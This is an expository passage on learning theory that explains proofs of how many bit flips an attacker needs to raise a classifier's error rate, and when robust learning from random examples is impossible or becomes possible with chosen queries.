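Diochnos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every classifier and every true rule, if all n-bit inputs are equally likely and "error" has the third meaning. If n is large and the classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, an attacker can raise the error rate to at least 50 per cent by flipping about 1.17√n bits, and to 99 per cent by flipping about 2.34√n. For 10,000-bit inputs, these are 117 and 234 flips.

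The proof depends on how many inputs lie within a given number of flips of an error. That count is smallest when the errors form a Hamming ball, such as all inputs with very few 1s. The number of 1s in a random input has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, so the 1 per cent of inputs with the fewest 1s lie at least 2.33 standard deviations, or about 1.17√n flips, below the mean. With that many flips, an attacker can reach an error from half of all inputs.

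The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors. Diochnos and colleagues also acknowledge that their results do not cover images, whose bit patterns are not all equally likely.

### When robust learning becomes impossible

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) asked whether an algorithm can learn a robust classifier from a number of random labelled examples that grows only polynomially with the number of input bits. They too count a prediction as an error if it is wrong at the new point.

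If the examples may come from any distribution, an attacker who can flip a single bit makes robust learning impossible. Suppose the true label is either the first bit or the second, and these two bits are always equal in the data. Both rules fit every example, so a learner can't tell which is right from any amount of data, and ordinary learning succeeds with either. But if an attacker changes (1, 1) to (1, 0), the rules disagree, and any answer is wrong under one of them. The learner's error rates under attack for the two rules therefore add up to at least 100 per cent, so at least one is 50 per cent or more. Gourdeau and colleagues extend the result to every class of rules except trivial ones, which contain either a single rule or two rules that disagree on every input.

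When all inputs are equally likely, the limit is higher. For rules that require certain bits all to be 1, robust learning is possible if the number of flips grows no faster than log n, and impossible with polynomially many examples if it grows faster. For example, suppose two rules each require a different set of 40 bits. A random input has about a one in a trillion chance of satisfying either rule, so a learner given a million examples will almost certainly see only the label 0 and be unable to tell the rules apart. Yet in more than half of all inputs, at least 20 of the second rule's bits are already 1. An attacker with 20 flips can set the rest to 1, which satisfies the second rule but almost never the first.

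These results assume that the learning algorithm receives only random examples. If it can request labels for inputs it chooses, it can start with all bits at 1, which satisfies any such rule, and set each bit to 0 in turn while the others stay at 1. The label changes exactly when the rule requires that bit to be 1. After n requests the algorithm knows the rule, and no number of flips can cause an error.
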